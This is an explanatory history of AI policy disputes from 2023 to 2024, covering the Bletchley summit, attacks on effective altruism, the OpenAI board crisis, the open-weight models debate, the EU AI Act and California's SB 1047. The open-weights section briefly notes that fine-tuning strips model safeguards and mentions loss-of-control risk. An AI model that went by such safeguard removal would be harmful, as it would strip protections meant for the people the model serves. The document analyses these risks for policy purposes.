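A wrongful imprisonment can ruin a life, but a court can release the prisoner and pay compensation, while nobody can reverse an extinction. If "existential" covers both, officials need another word for harms that are permanent and affect everyone. But Harris was arguing about who deserves a government's attention, and her examples supported that argument effectively. The chair's notes from one discussion at Bletchley that day, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), similarly describe AI's effects on society as "an existential threat to democracy,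 human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Marietje Schaake, who chaired that discussion, also signed the civil society participants' statement.

### The declaration beside the criticism

The Bletchley Declaration uses many of the critics' terms. The table compares what the governments wrote about each subject with the joint work they planned.

| Subject | What the governments wrote | Joint work planned |
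|---|---|---|
| Human rights, fairness, bias and privacy | Critically important and urgent | None; they welcomed work in other forums |
| Jobs | Employment is one of several areas where AI is already in use and poses significant risks | None |
| Power of large companies | Nothing | None |
| Developing countries | International cooperation should help them build AI capacity and close the "development gap" | None in the declaration; the UK and its partners announced a separate £80 million programme |
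| Disinformation | Frontier AI may make it worse | Only as a frontier risk |
| Cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Shared evidence, safety tests, national policies and a research network |

The governments acknowledged most of the harms in the letter but planned to work together only on frontier AI. They did not mention the power of a few companies, which was Kak's main complaint and one of the harms in the letter.

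The letter probably did not lead to the passages on rights, since it appeared only two days before the declaration and Sunak had been negotiating the wording for weeks. Some signatories may have influenced officials earlier, or governments such as the United States may themselves have asked for these passages.

John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thought the governments had "stretched" the concept of safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". He hoped they had recognised that existential-risk framing was too narrow, but he also considered the less flattering possibilities that the talk of existential risk was a publicity device or that "safety" was a neutral word rival factions could accept. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* developed the same reading and found earlier worries about the summit's framing "somewhat misplaced".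 It also criticised the summit declaration for listing values without any structure or indication of which should come first.

Brent Mittelstadt, a colleague of Tasioulas at Oxford, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He complained that the summit had defined safety narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and had ignored a decade of research on the harms of existing systems. The two readings are compatible because Tasioulas noticed the stretched meaning of safety in the declaration's statements of principle, while Mittelstadt's complaint fits its plan of work, which was more likely to determine what officials did next.

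People who feared extinction were not satisfied either. In the commentary *On the UK Summit*, a supporter of stronger action complained that the declaration "neglected existential risk", while Castro had accused the same governments of endorsing the idea. The declaration's use of "catastrophic" allowed both complaints, since an attack that kills a million people is a catastrophe but does not threaten the species.

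### The defence of a narrow scope

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that without Bletchley there would have been no summit, rather than a better one, because Britain had not competed to host an event that would have happened anyway. He also thought Sunak had been right to invite China, because global rules would be worth little without its signature.

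Martin defended the summit but accepted a version of the distraction argument. He did not think extinction was the most pressing danger. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had paid less attention to the software flaws that let thieves steal data every day. He feared that hype about AI could cause the same mistake.

The case for a narrow agenda came more from the organisers. British officials pointed to other bodies' work on present harms, and they wanted a broader group of countries than those bodies offered. CSIS counted nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit for Sunak, also rejected the claim that its subject was remote. He told reporters that it was about "next year's models".

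Clifford had found it surprisingly easy to discuss these risks in China. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, he recalled that people there wanted to talk about much the same risks that a post on an effective altruism forum would list. The organisers also seem to have avoided subjects that would have divided the participants. CSIS observed that the discussion of cybersecurity covered criminals and other non-state groups, although many in Washington were more worried about the Chinese state. Biometric surveillance, one of the complaints in the letter, would probably have been just as awkward.

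This is good evidence that a narrow agenda helped bring China in, but it does not show that a broader one would have kept China out. China signed a declaration that mentions human rights, fairness and privacy, so general language on these subjects was no obstacle. Specific commitments might have been, but nobody at Bletchley tested that. Robert Trager, who directs Oxford's AI governance programme, thought China's presence had created a forum for broader engagement than a G7-style group could offer. He also pointed out that the summit had put off the hardest part, agreeing on international standards and oversight.

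### What each critic had gained by 3 November

The letter's coordinators had won recognition but no power. The UK government wrote in the chair's summary that participants wanted governments to tackle current harms "with the same energy" as frontier risks. But no one had promised unions a place at the next summit, and Sunak had not agreed to any new law. The People's Panel finished its work on 3 November, the day after the leaders left.

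Kak spoke directly to the people she was criticising, and could afterwards quote the US vice president in support. One group at the summit also warned against the kind of concentrated power that developed with the internet. Kak did not persuade the governments to include competition in their declaration.

The summit discussed near-term harms, as Gomez wanted, but they remained secondary. Castro lost the argument over the word "catastrophic", but the governments endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation and placed no binding limits on developers. In practice, this was closer to what he wanted than to what Kak or the unions wanted. Castro can take little credit for it, because Sunak had ruled out early regulation before the summit began.

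## Rival attacks on effective altruism, late 2023 to 2024

Donors linked to effective altruism funded much of the early work on severe AI risks. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, two groups of critics who also condemned each other began to attack the movement itself. Accelerationists accused it of holding back progress, and AI-ethics critics traced its ideas to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children.

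### Effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, posting as Beff Jezos, announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022. That July, he and another anonymous poster, bayeslord, set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), basing it on physics. Timnit Gebru called the people behind effective accelerationism "absolutely bonkers", according to RealClearBooks' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024).

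Verdon and bayeslord started from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who proposed that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture usable energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. Living things do this well, and intelligent ones do it better. Verdon and bayeslord then treated companies and markets as larger intelligences that do it better still, which made capitalism itself a form of intelligence. They argued that regulators rely on simple models of a system too complex to predict, and that their rules reduce the variety of experiments that lets a civilisation adapt. They concluded that people should instead follow the "will of the universe" and speed up growth.

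Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, objected in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that England's theory is speculative and does not extend to economics. Even if it did, a tendency in nature would not create a duty to further it. A forest fire also turns energy into entropy quickly, but that is no reason to start one. The case against regulation can be made without the physics, because it rests on an older argument that markets draw on more knowledge than officials have, though that argument has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

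Verdon put the chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI) at "zero or near zero". But he and bayeslord declared no particular allegiance to biological life and expected intelligence to move into machines as it spread to the stars. On that view, machines replacing people would not clearly be a failure, so his low estimate offers limited reassurance that humans would survive.

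### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Marc Andreessen argued in June 2023 that AI would save the world. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, extended the argument to technology in general. He named three sources of economic growth: population, natural resources and technology. Since populations are shrinking in rich countries and natural resources are limited, he concluded that only technology can sustain growth, and that free markets are the best way to direct it.

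Andreessen wrote that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. Among these ideas he listed "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "sustainability" and "social responsibility", which he considered names for a "mass demoralization campaign" that had lasted six decades. He was especially scornful of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. He blamed it for stopping the spread of nuclear power. The "patron saints" listed at the end of the manifesto included the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord.

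Andreessen argued that AI could prevent many deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so anyone who slows it down lets some of those people die. He called this "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said he would have made a powerful case if he had stopped before listing his enemies.

Delay can certainly kill, but medicines regulators have to weigh the risk that patients will die waiting for a good drug against the risk that a bad drug will kill the people who take it. Andreessen counted only the deaths from delay because he had already decided that AI would not destroy humanity, so his argument cannot persuade someone who doubts that premise. He also treated AI as a single thing, although a pause in training the largest models need not delay a program that finds tumours in scans.

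### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru had already attacked longtermism in March 2023 with her Stochastic Parrots co-authors. She and Torres were then writing a paper about the beliefs behind the race to build AGI. They kept having to explain that one influential person belonged to several overlapping movements, so they invented an acronym, TESCREAL. The journal First Monday published the paper in April 2024 in its special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. Gebru and Torres explained the acronym's seven terms at a public event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*.

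| Letter | Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to transform the human body and mind |
| E | Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, prominent in the early 1990s |
| S | Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will rapidly become far more intelligent than people |
| C | Cosmism | Humanity's successors should settle space and redesign the universe |
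| R | Rationalism | People should learn to reason better, partly in order to build such a future |
| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| L | Longtermism | Protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority |

The link to eugenics is transhumanism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarised Gebru and Torres's history. A first wave of eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer. Some twentieth-century eugenicists also developed transhumanism, including, according to Globaia, the biologist Julian Huxley, a president of the British Eugenics Society. From the 1990s, a second wave hoped to use genetic engineering and other technologies to change people within a single generation.

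Gebru and Torres also argued that the old prejudices survived in the movements, citing a preoccupation with IQ and members' support for Charles Murray, an American writer whom they accused of scientific racism. They gave Nick Bostrom as an example of the overlap between movements. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, took part in Extropianism, is a transhumanist and helped found longtermism.

They concluded from this that people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human, share an ideology with people who want it. Both groups expect AGI to bring either paradise or catastrophe, and they differ mainly over how likely catastrophe is. Torres imagined a map of ideologies five feet across, with effective altruism and accelerationism about an inch apart and AI ethics three feet away. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, repeats Torres's judgement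 that effective altruism and accelerationism have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

There is good evidence that the AI safety and accelerationist camps resemble each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of halting AI, founded his research institute to speed AI up and later changed his mind. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, has argued for settling space and worried about technological stagnation, much as Verdon does. But Torres maps people by their hopes for the distant future. Legislators have to decide whether to restrict AI now, and Yudkowsky and Verdon hold nearly opposite positions on that question.

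The thesis also fits poorly with the charge that companies warn of extinction to sell their products. Ethan Zuckerman, who used the acronym critically in Prospect, thought both "doomers" and accelerationists were sincere. But according to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres argued that companies use the language of existential risk to call themselves safety organisations while building unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for them.

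Gebru and Torres's best argument about safety is that nobody can design a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas engineers can test a bridge or a medical device because they know what it is for. This argument doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Gebru and Torres therefore wanted developers to give up on AGI and build systems with defined purposes. Government testers can check a general-purpose model for particular dangers, as Britain's AI Safety Institute planned to do, but this leaves many uses untested.

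### Two attacks that also hit each other

| | *Notes on e/acc* (2022) | Techno-Optimist Manifesto (2023) | TESCREAL paper (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | Criticised for its "anti-AGI factions" | Not named | One of seven linked ideologies |
| Fear of extinction | A mistake by "AGI alarmists" | Part of a demoralisation campaign | A way to avoid responsibility for present harms |
| AI ethics | Not named | "Tech ethics" is an enemy idea | The field that Gebru works in |
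| Accelerationists | The movement's founders | "Patron saints" | Andreessen appears among the wealthy supporters |
| What to do | Let markets find uses for AI | Build faster | Stop trying to build AGI |

Andreessen attacked effective altruism's main concern without naming the movement, whereas Verdon and bayeslord named it. Gebru and Torres also reject making extinction the centre of AI policy, but their other views rule out an alliance with these critics. Andreessen treated existential risk and AI ethics as one campaign against technology. Gebru and Torres separated the two, and grouped Andreessen with Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire who paid for much of effective altruism's work on AI. If effective altruists lost their influence, Andreessen would want investors and engineers to have it, and Gebru would not see that as an improvement.

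### The reporting on funded advisers

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely aligned with effective altruism. On 13 October 2023, three days before the manifesto appeared, Politico published an investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which found that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

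Bordelon documented Open Philanthropy's funding well. In 2022, the foundation set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows, who worked through a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, and a fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had one who came straight from OpenAI. The foundation also gave $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and, in 2023, more than $15 million to RAND, a large policy research organisation. Open Philanthropy had financial or personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

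Critics inferred that the fellows would steer Congress away from present harms and towards licences that protected those two companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress". This goes beyond the evidence, since a foundation paid the fellows, and Bordelon identified no provision that a fellow had put into a bill. Horizon denied that it chose people for their views on long-term risk, but a 2022 planning document had invited candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophes, while also promising ideological diversity.

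Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, made the clearest attempt at persuasion. In April 2023 he wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the document was unfinished. Blumenthal later proposed licences too, but Sam Altman had suggested them in a public hearing, so Alstott's effect is impossible to isolate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who was also part of the network, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

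Within days, the story was being retold in stronger terms. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence". Yet Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* had publicly invited applications and listed congressional offices among the possible hosts. A narrower complaint from David Skaggs, a former congressman, holds up better. He thought the use of Horizon obscured who was ultimately paying.

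Later evidence suggests that the think tanks had some influence. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had informed new export controls and a White House action expected the next week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Matheny had reason to exaggerate RAND's importance, but his statement is more direct evidence than a list of grants. It still does not show that present harms got less attention as a result, because President Biden's executive order at the end of that month also addressed them.

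Bordelon devoted one sentence of his article to Britain, asserting that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" its efforts to regulate advanced AI, but he gave no names or sums. The Bletchley programme is consistent with that claim, but Rishi Sunak could have chosen the same programme after listening to Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board fired Altman. He was back within a week, and Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats. Many commentators thought effective altruists had tried to slow AGI and accelerationists had beaten them. Torres reported that some effective altruists feared the crisis would hurt their reputation as badly as the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's most prominent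 supporters. The crisis also brought accelerationism to a wider public, according to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*.

The dismissal, the return and the change of directors are established facts, but the motive for the dismissal is an inference. In its announcement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" and did not mention the speed of AI development. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that an outside law firm had traced the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or pace. OpenAI had an interest in that finding. The two explanations are also not entirely separate, because a board responsible for safety depends on honest information from its chief executive.

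The labels also fit the people badly. Altman had signed the extinction statement and asked Congress to introduce AI licensing. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, called himself a "doomer" who was "basically e/acc" about everything except human-level AI. The popular account could damage effective altruism even if it was wrong, because it let opponents say simply that effective altruists had gained power over a leading company and misused it.

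### Whether an idea's origin matters

Defenders of AI-safety work responded to the TESCREAL thesis by arguing that an idea's origin does not settle its truth. Francis Galton, a eugenicist, helped develop the statistical concept of correlation, and researchers now use it to detect racial bias in algorithms. Nobody rejects their results because of Galton's views. Similarly, whether engineers can control a very capable AI system depends on how such systems behave, not on the history of transhumanism.

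Bristow and colleagues used the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and a particular conception of it. They argued that someone can reject the longtermist conception of AI safety, with its hopes for AGI and space settlement, and still want AI to be safe. They also thought critics should identify which parts of safety research the objectionable ideas had influenced, instead of condemning all of it.

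This reply succeeds against anyone who cites eugenics as proof that the danger is imaginary, but it is weaker on questions of value. A movement's history is a good reason to check for old prejudices when the movement decides which future is worth protecting or whose intelligence counts. The same test applies to Verdon, who borrowed a theorem from Ronald Fisher, a statistician and eugenicist. The theorem can be true despite Fisher's politics, but it does not show that markets should be free of regulation.

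### Whether the warnings depend on effective altruism

The second reply is that many people who warn of extinction are not effective altruists. The interviews with signers of the pause letter had shown that their motives were mixed. Bristow and colleagues note that the political left and right both include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it. Torres accepted that many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare and have little interest in AGI.

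Gebru and Torres had partly anticipated this. They acknowledged that many people who work on AGI do not hold TESCREAL beliefs, and claimed only that those beliefs drive the race to build AGI. Shared members and donors cannot establish that causal claim. Companies might have raced for profit alone, and *Effective obfuscation* comes close to this view when it calls both movements a "thin philosophical veneer" over the technology industry's usual impulses. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, also questioned whether the label explains anything.

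The second reply is weaker against Bordelon's reporting. Hinton and Bengio did not need effective altruism to become worried, but the Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy a few months before it organised the extinction statement they signed. The movement's money probably helped their concerns reach ministers.

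## The dispute over open-weight models, 2023 to 2024

The dispute over open-weight models was about whether developers should let anyone download their models, a step they can't reverse. The attacks on effective altruism had mostly been about who influenced AI policy. The open-weights dispute led AI-ethics critics and technology investors to sign a joint statement. It also contributed to fights in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento, where some of the same people took opposite sides.

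### Why openness divided the critics

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or correct a fault for everyone at once. It gives up these powers when it publishes the weights, and according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), it cannot make sure every copy receives safety updates. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples).

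Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They warn that fine-tuning can even weaken safeguards by accident. But they expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, since running and modifying such a model takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

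Openness also has benefits that AI-ethics critics care about. Outsiders can check an open model for bias and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. A hospital can run it without sending patients' data to another company. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may say, while users of an open one can change this.

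These benefits have limits. Researchers who want to trace the source of a bias usually need the training data as well as the weights, and most developers of open models keep that data private. Kapoor and colleagues also thought open models were unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power. Amba Kak's main complaint at Bletchley was about that dominance.

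### The Mozilla statement

Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. The statement conceded that people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary ones, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It described the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm as "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power, and called for more independent research, more public scrutiny and lower barriers for new companies.

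In all, 1,821 people signed. They included Kak, Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane and Joy Buolamwini, all known for work on the present harms of AI, as well as Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French minister for digital affairs, also signed. Anjney Midha of Marc Andreessen's investment firm signed two weeks after Andreessen listed "tech ethics" among his enemies.

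This was the clearest formal alliance between the camps. AI-ethics critics and technologists signed the same text, whereas in June Ng had only quoted Emily Bender in support of his own doubts. The signatories kept the agreement narrow. They acknowledged that they differed on how developers should manage and release open models, and they neither endorsed nor rejected any particular law.

A week later, two signatories criticised their opponents more directly in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), complaining that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose rules that would shut down open-source AI. They also objected to the Bletchley summit's reliance on companies to regulate themselves, which LeCun and Mensch had less reason to oppose.

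The signatories relied heavily on an imperfect comparison with the history of software. When volunteers find a flaw in an open-source program, they can usually write a patch for it. Researchers who find a dangerous ability in an open model can warn people, but an attacker has no reason to install a safer version.

The signatories soon disagreed about how governments should regulate open-source AI. On 8 November, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told US senators that open-source developers should also face binding rules, though not licences. Mensch was arguing for regulating only the applications built on a model. Surman (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, was sceptical of such proposals because some faults, such as bias, arise when the developer first trains the model. He also warned that some companies used talk of openness as "a facade" for their own interests.

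### How to measure marginal risk

The statement's claim that closed models are just as vulnerable to abuse as open ones needed evidence. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues offered a method for testing it. The group of 25 included Arvind Narayanan and Seth Lazar, as well as employees of Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations with an interest in open models.

They asked how much risk an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. An analyst answers this in six steps, which the table applies to one of the paper's examples, sexual images altered to show a real person without their consent.

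| Step | Question | Answer for altered sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Individuals and online groups make images of public figures or people they know |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Already serious: people used Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
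| 3. Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Social media platforms can remove known images, but many people already have the software |
| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | Users can fine-tune a model to depict a specific person, and non-experts can then use it; there are documented victims |
| 5. New defences | How easily could society adapt? | With difficulty, because the models run on a phone or laptop; acting against specially tailored models and the spread of images is more feasible |
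| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | People will go on misusing models already released, even if later ones are safer, and can move to anonymous or encrypted platforms |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They made this judgement in early 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

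The evidence on biological weapons was weaker than many warnings implied. In a summary for Stanford HAI, Kapoor and colleagues called an MIT study a "cautionary tale" of what goes wrong when researchers do not compare open models with closed ones or a web search. Six of the seven misuse studies they examined left out part of the analysis. Those six had not measured how much risk open models added, but this does not show that the risks were small.

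The method is also limited to dangers that someone has already identified, and it does not include a way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside AI takeover scenarios, so their results do not apply to loss of control.

The example is awkward for the Mozilla alliance because the added risk was clearest for a present harm, which Kamala Harris had described in London, and not for the biological attacks that worried frontier-safety advocates. An AI-ethics critic could therefore accept the method and still want limits on some open models.

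### The reply from frontier-safety advocates

Low marginal risk in early 2024 could not establish whether developers should release later models openly. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), researchers had already argued that the risks of open release would grow as models became more capable. They expected that developers would need to keep some future models closed, and looked for other ways to provide the benefits of openness.

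Kapoor and colleagues agreed that the risk would change as models and defences improved. The disagreement was about what governments should do before the evidence was available. Governments that wait for proof that a model is dangerous may get it only when nobody can withdraw the model, but if they act on a forecast, they give up research and competition now to prevent a harm that may never happen.

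Using the previous release as the baseline can also hide a large total increase in risk. If each of ten releases makes some attack 5 per cent more likely to succeed than the release before it, the chance of success rises by more than 60 per cent overall. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's August 2025 assessment of its open-weight model gpt-oss, warned of this problem. It judged the model's marginal risk in biology and cybersecurity to be small, but advised developers to consider the total risk as well. The paper described its results as noisy, partly because most of the tests were harmless substitutes for steps in a real attack. OpenAI also had an interest in finding that the risk was small.

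By January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, there was broad agreement that marginal risk was the right measure, but there is still no agreement on its size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and describes the extra risk they pose as unclear. Either side can cite that gap. An open model released a year later adds little risk if attackers can easily bypass the safeguards on closed models, but it gives them new capabilities if those safeguards work.

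The work of Tse and colleagues shows how far the two sides had moved by November 2026. They want developers of open models to use stricter warning thresholds than developers of closed ones, because an open developer has fewer ways to correct a mistake. But they left loss of control off their list of risks that open weights add, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. So far, the case for restricting open weights therefore rests mainly on the risk of misuse rather than loss of control.

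### Foundation models in the EU AI Act

Mistral objected to the duties that the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to place on developers of foundation models. According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), Mensch told a conference in October 2023 that his company's models were like a programming language, which people can use to write either useful software or malware. He thought the companies that built applications should make them safe. He made the same argument in a November statement, which Willison (2023) reproduced: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage."

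The comparison with a programming language is weak because a model acquires biases and knowledge of chemistry in training, before any application exists, whereas a language comes with neither. *Protect the EU AI Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) also points out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models.

Mensch had support from governments. On 9 November, officials from several member states opposed any rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the change to France, Germany and Italy, which were under pressure from national companies such as Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach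 pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The proposal would initially impose no penalties, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

Mistral was well placed to influence France. It had opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer and put Cédric O, a former French digital minister, in charge of EU relations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) describes him as someone President Macron listened to. O, Mensch and Barrot had all signed the Mozilla statement nine days before the talks broke down. These connections make Mistral's influence plausible but do not show how large it was, because France had its own industrial ambitions and large American companies were also lobbying.

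People who had quarrelled all year agreed in opposing the three governments' plan. The Future of Life Institute opposed it. So did Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, though its concerns in *Byte by byte* (2023) were fundamental rights, copyright and the environment. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, complained in *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* that small businesses using AI would face government regulation while a handful of large developers regulated themselves.

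In December, after 36 hours of talks, negotiators reached a deal that rejected pure self-regulation. All developers of general-purpose models would have to meet documentation and copyright requirements, with partial exemptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to test them and reduce severe risks. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) still called the result a major victory for the largest companies and accused Mistral and Aleph Alpha of helping them capture the process. A legal commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) argued that lawmakers should have required safety testing for every foundation model.

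In February 2024, Mistral announced a deal to offer its models to Microsoft's customers in return for computing power, as TIME reported. The deal gave Mistral's opponents an argument, because openness had not freed even a European favourite from depending on a large American firm. Mensch later softened his position, and in March 2025 he described the AI Act as premature but "in a workable state", according to Bertuzzi (2025).

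### The Commerce Department's report

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. Nearly 50 organisations and individuals wrote to the commerce secretary before the department's consultation closed in March 2024. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, organised the letter, which Mozilla (2024) summarised. The signatories ranged from opponents of housing discrimination to market-oriented groups. They asked the department to judge open models by their marginal risk and to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the publication of models.

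They cited a paper by Kapoor and colleagues, including Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology. Bankston said the benefits of open models were "rather clear", while their added risks were not. His claim goes further than the paper, which found the economic benefits largely undocumented and too little evidence on risk to support firm conclusions either way.

In its report, published at the end of July 2024, the department also adopted marginal risk as its test. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Openness advocates won the immediate decision, but new evidence could overturn the grounds for it.

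### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The version passed that August, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any model that existed in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). A company that fine-tuned a covered model would be responsible for the result if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

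The bill was about "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would have to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and be able to shut down the models they controlled
- test each model before release, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
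- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, a court could fine the developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

Legislators had to decide how much the law should rely on marginal risk. An early draft counted only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The committee thought this too generous, because the maker of a robot that stabbed people could argue that a person could just as easily have used a knife. The final text excluded only harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

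Openness advocates feared that a duty to shut models down would make it impossible to publish weights. In response, the committee limited the duty to copies the developer controlled. The harder problem was that developers would still have to take reasonable care that other people's lightly fine-tuned copies did not cause critical harm. The committee doubted that developers could guarantee this. It estimated, partly from leaked figures, that about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) could begin to change the behaviour of a model trained on 13 trillion.

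Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI pressed this point in a letter of 8 August. They argued that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note (Mozilla, 2024). They also objected to the vague standard of "reasonable assurance" and to the powers of a proposed new regulator, though they liked the plan for a public computing cluster. By the end of the month, legislators had replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and dropped the regulator as first proposed. Mozilla still thought the bill could seriously harm open source.

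Opponents with broader commercial or political objections included the California Chamber of Commerce, Ng, founders connected with the startup investor Y Combinator, most of the AI industry and eight Democratic members of Congress from California. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, according to The Verge.

The supporters were just as mixed. The Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk backed it, as did the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Actors who wrote to the governor said the bill was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone, largely adopting the frontier-safety argument. The National Organization for Women supported it for a different reason. Its president,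 Nunes, argued in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women* that the consequences of unregulated AI fall disproportionately on vulnerable people.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that it regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large models, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for important decisions or with sensitive data. He worried about holding back innovation and wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

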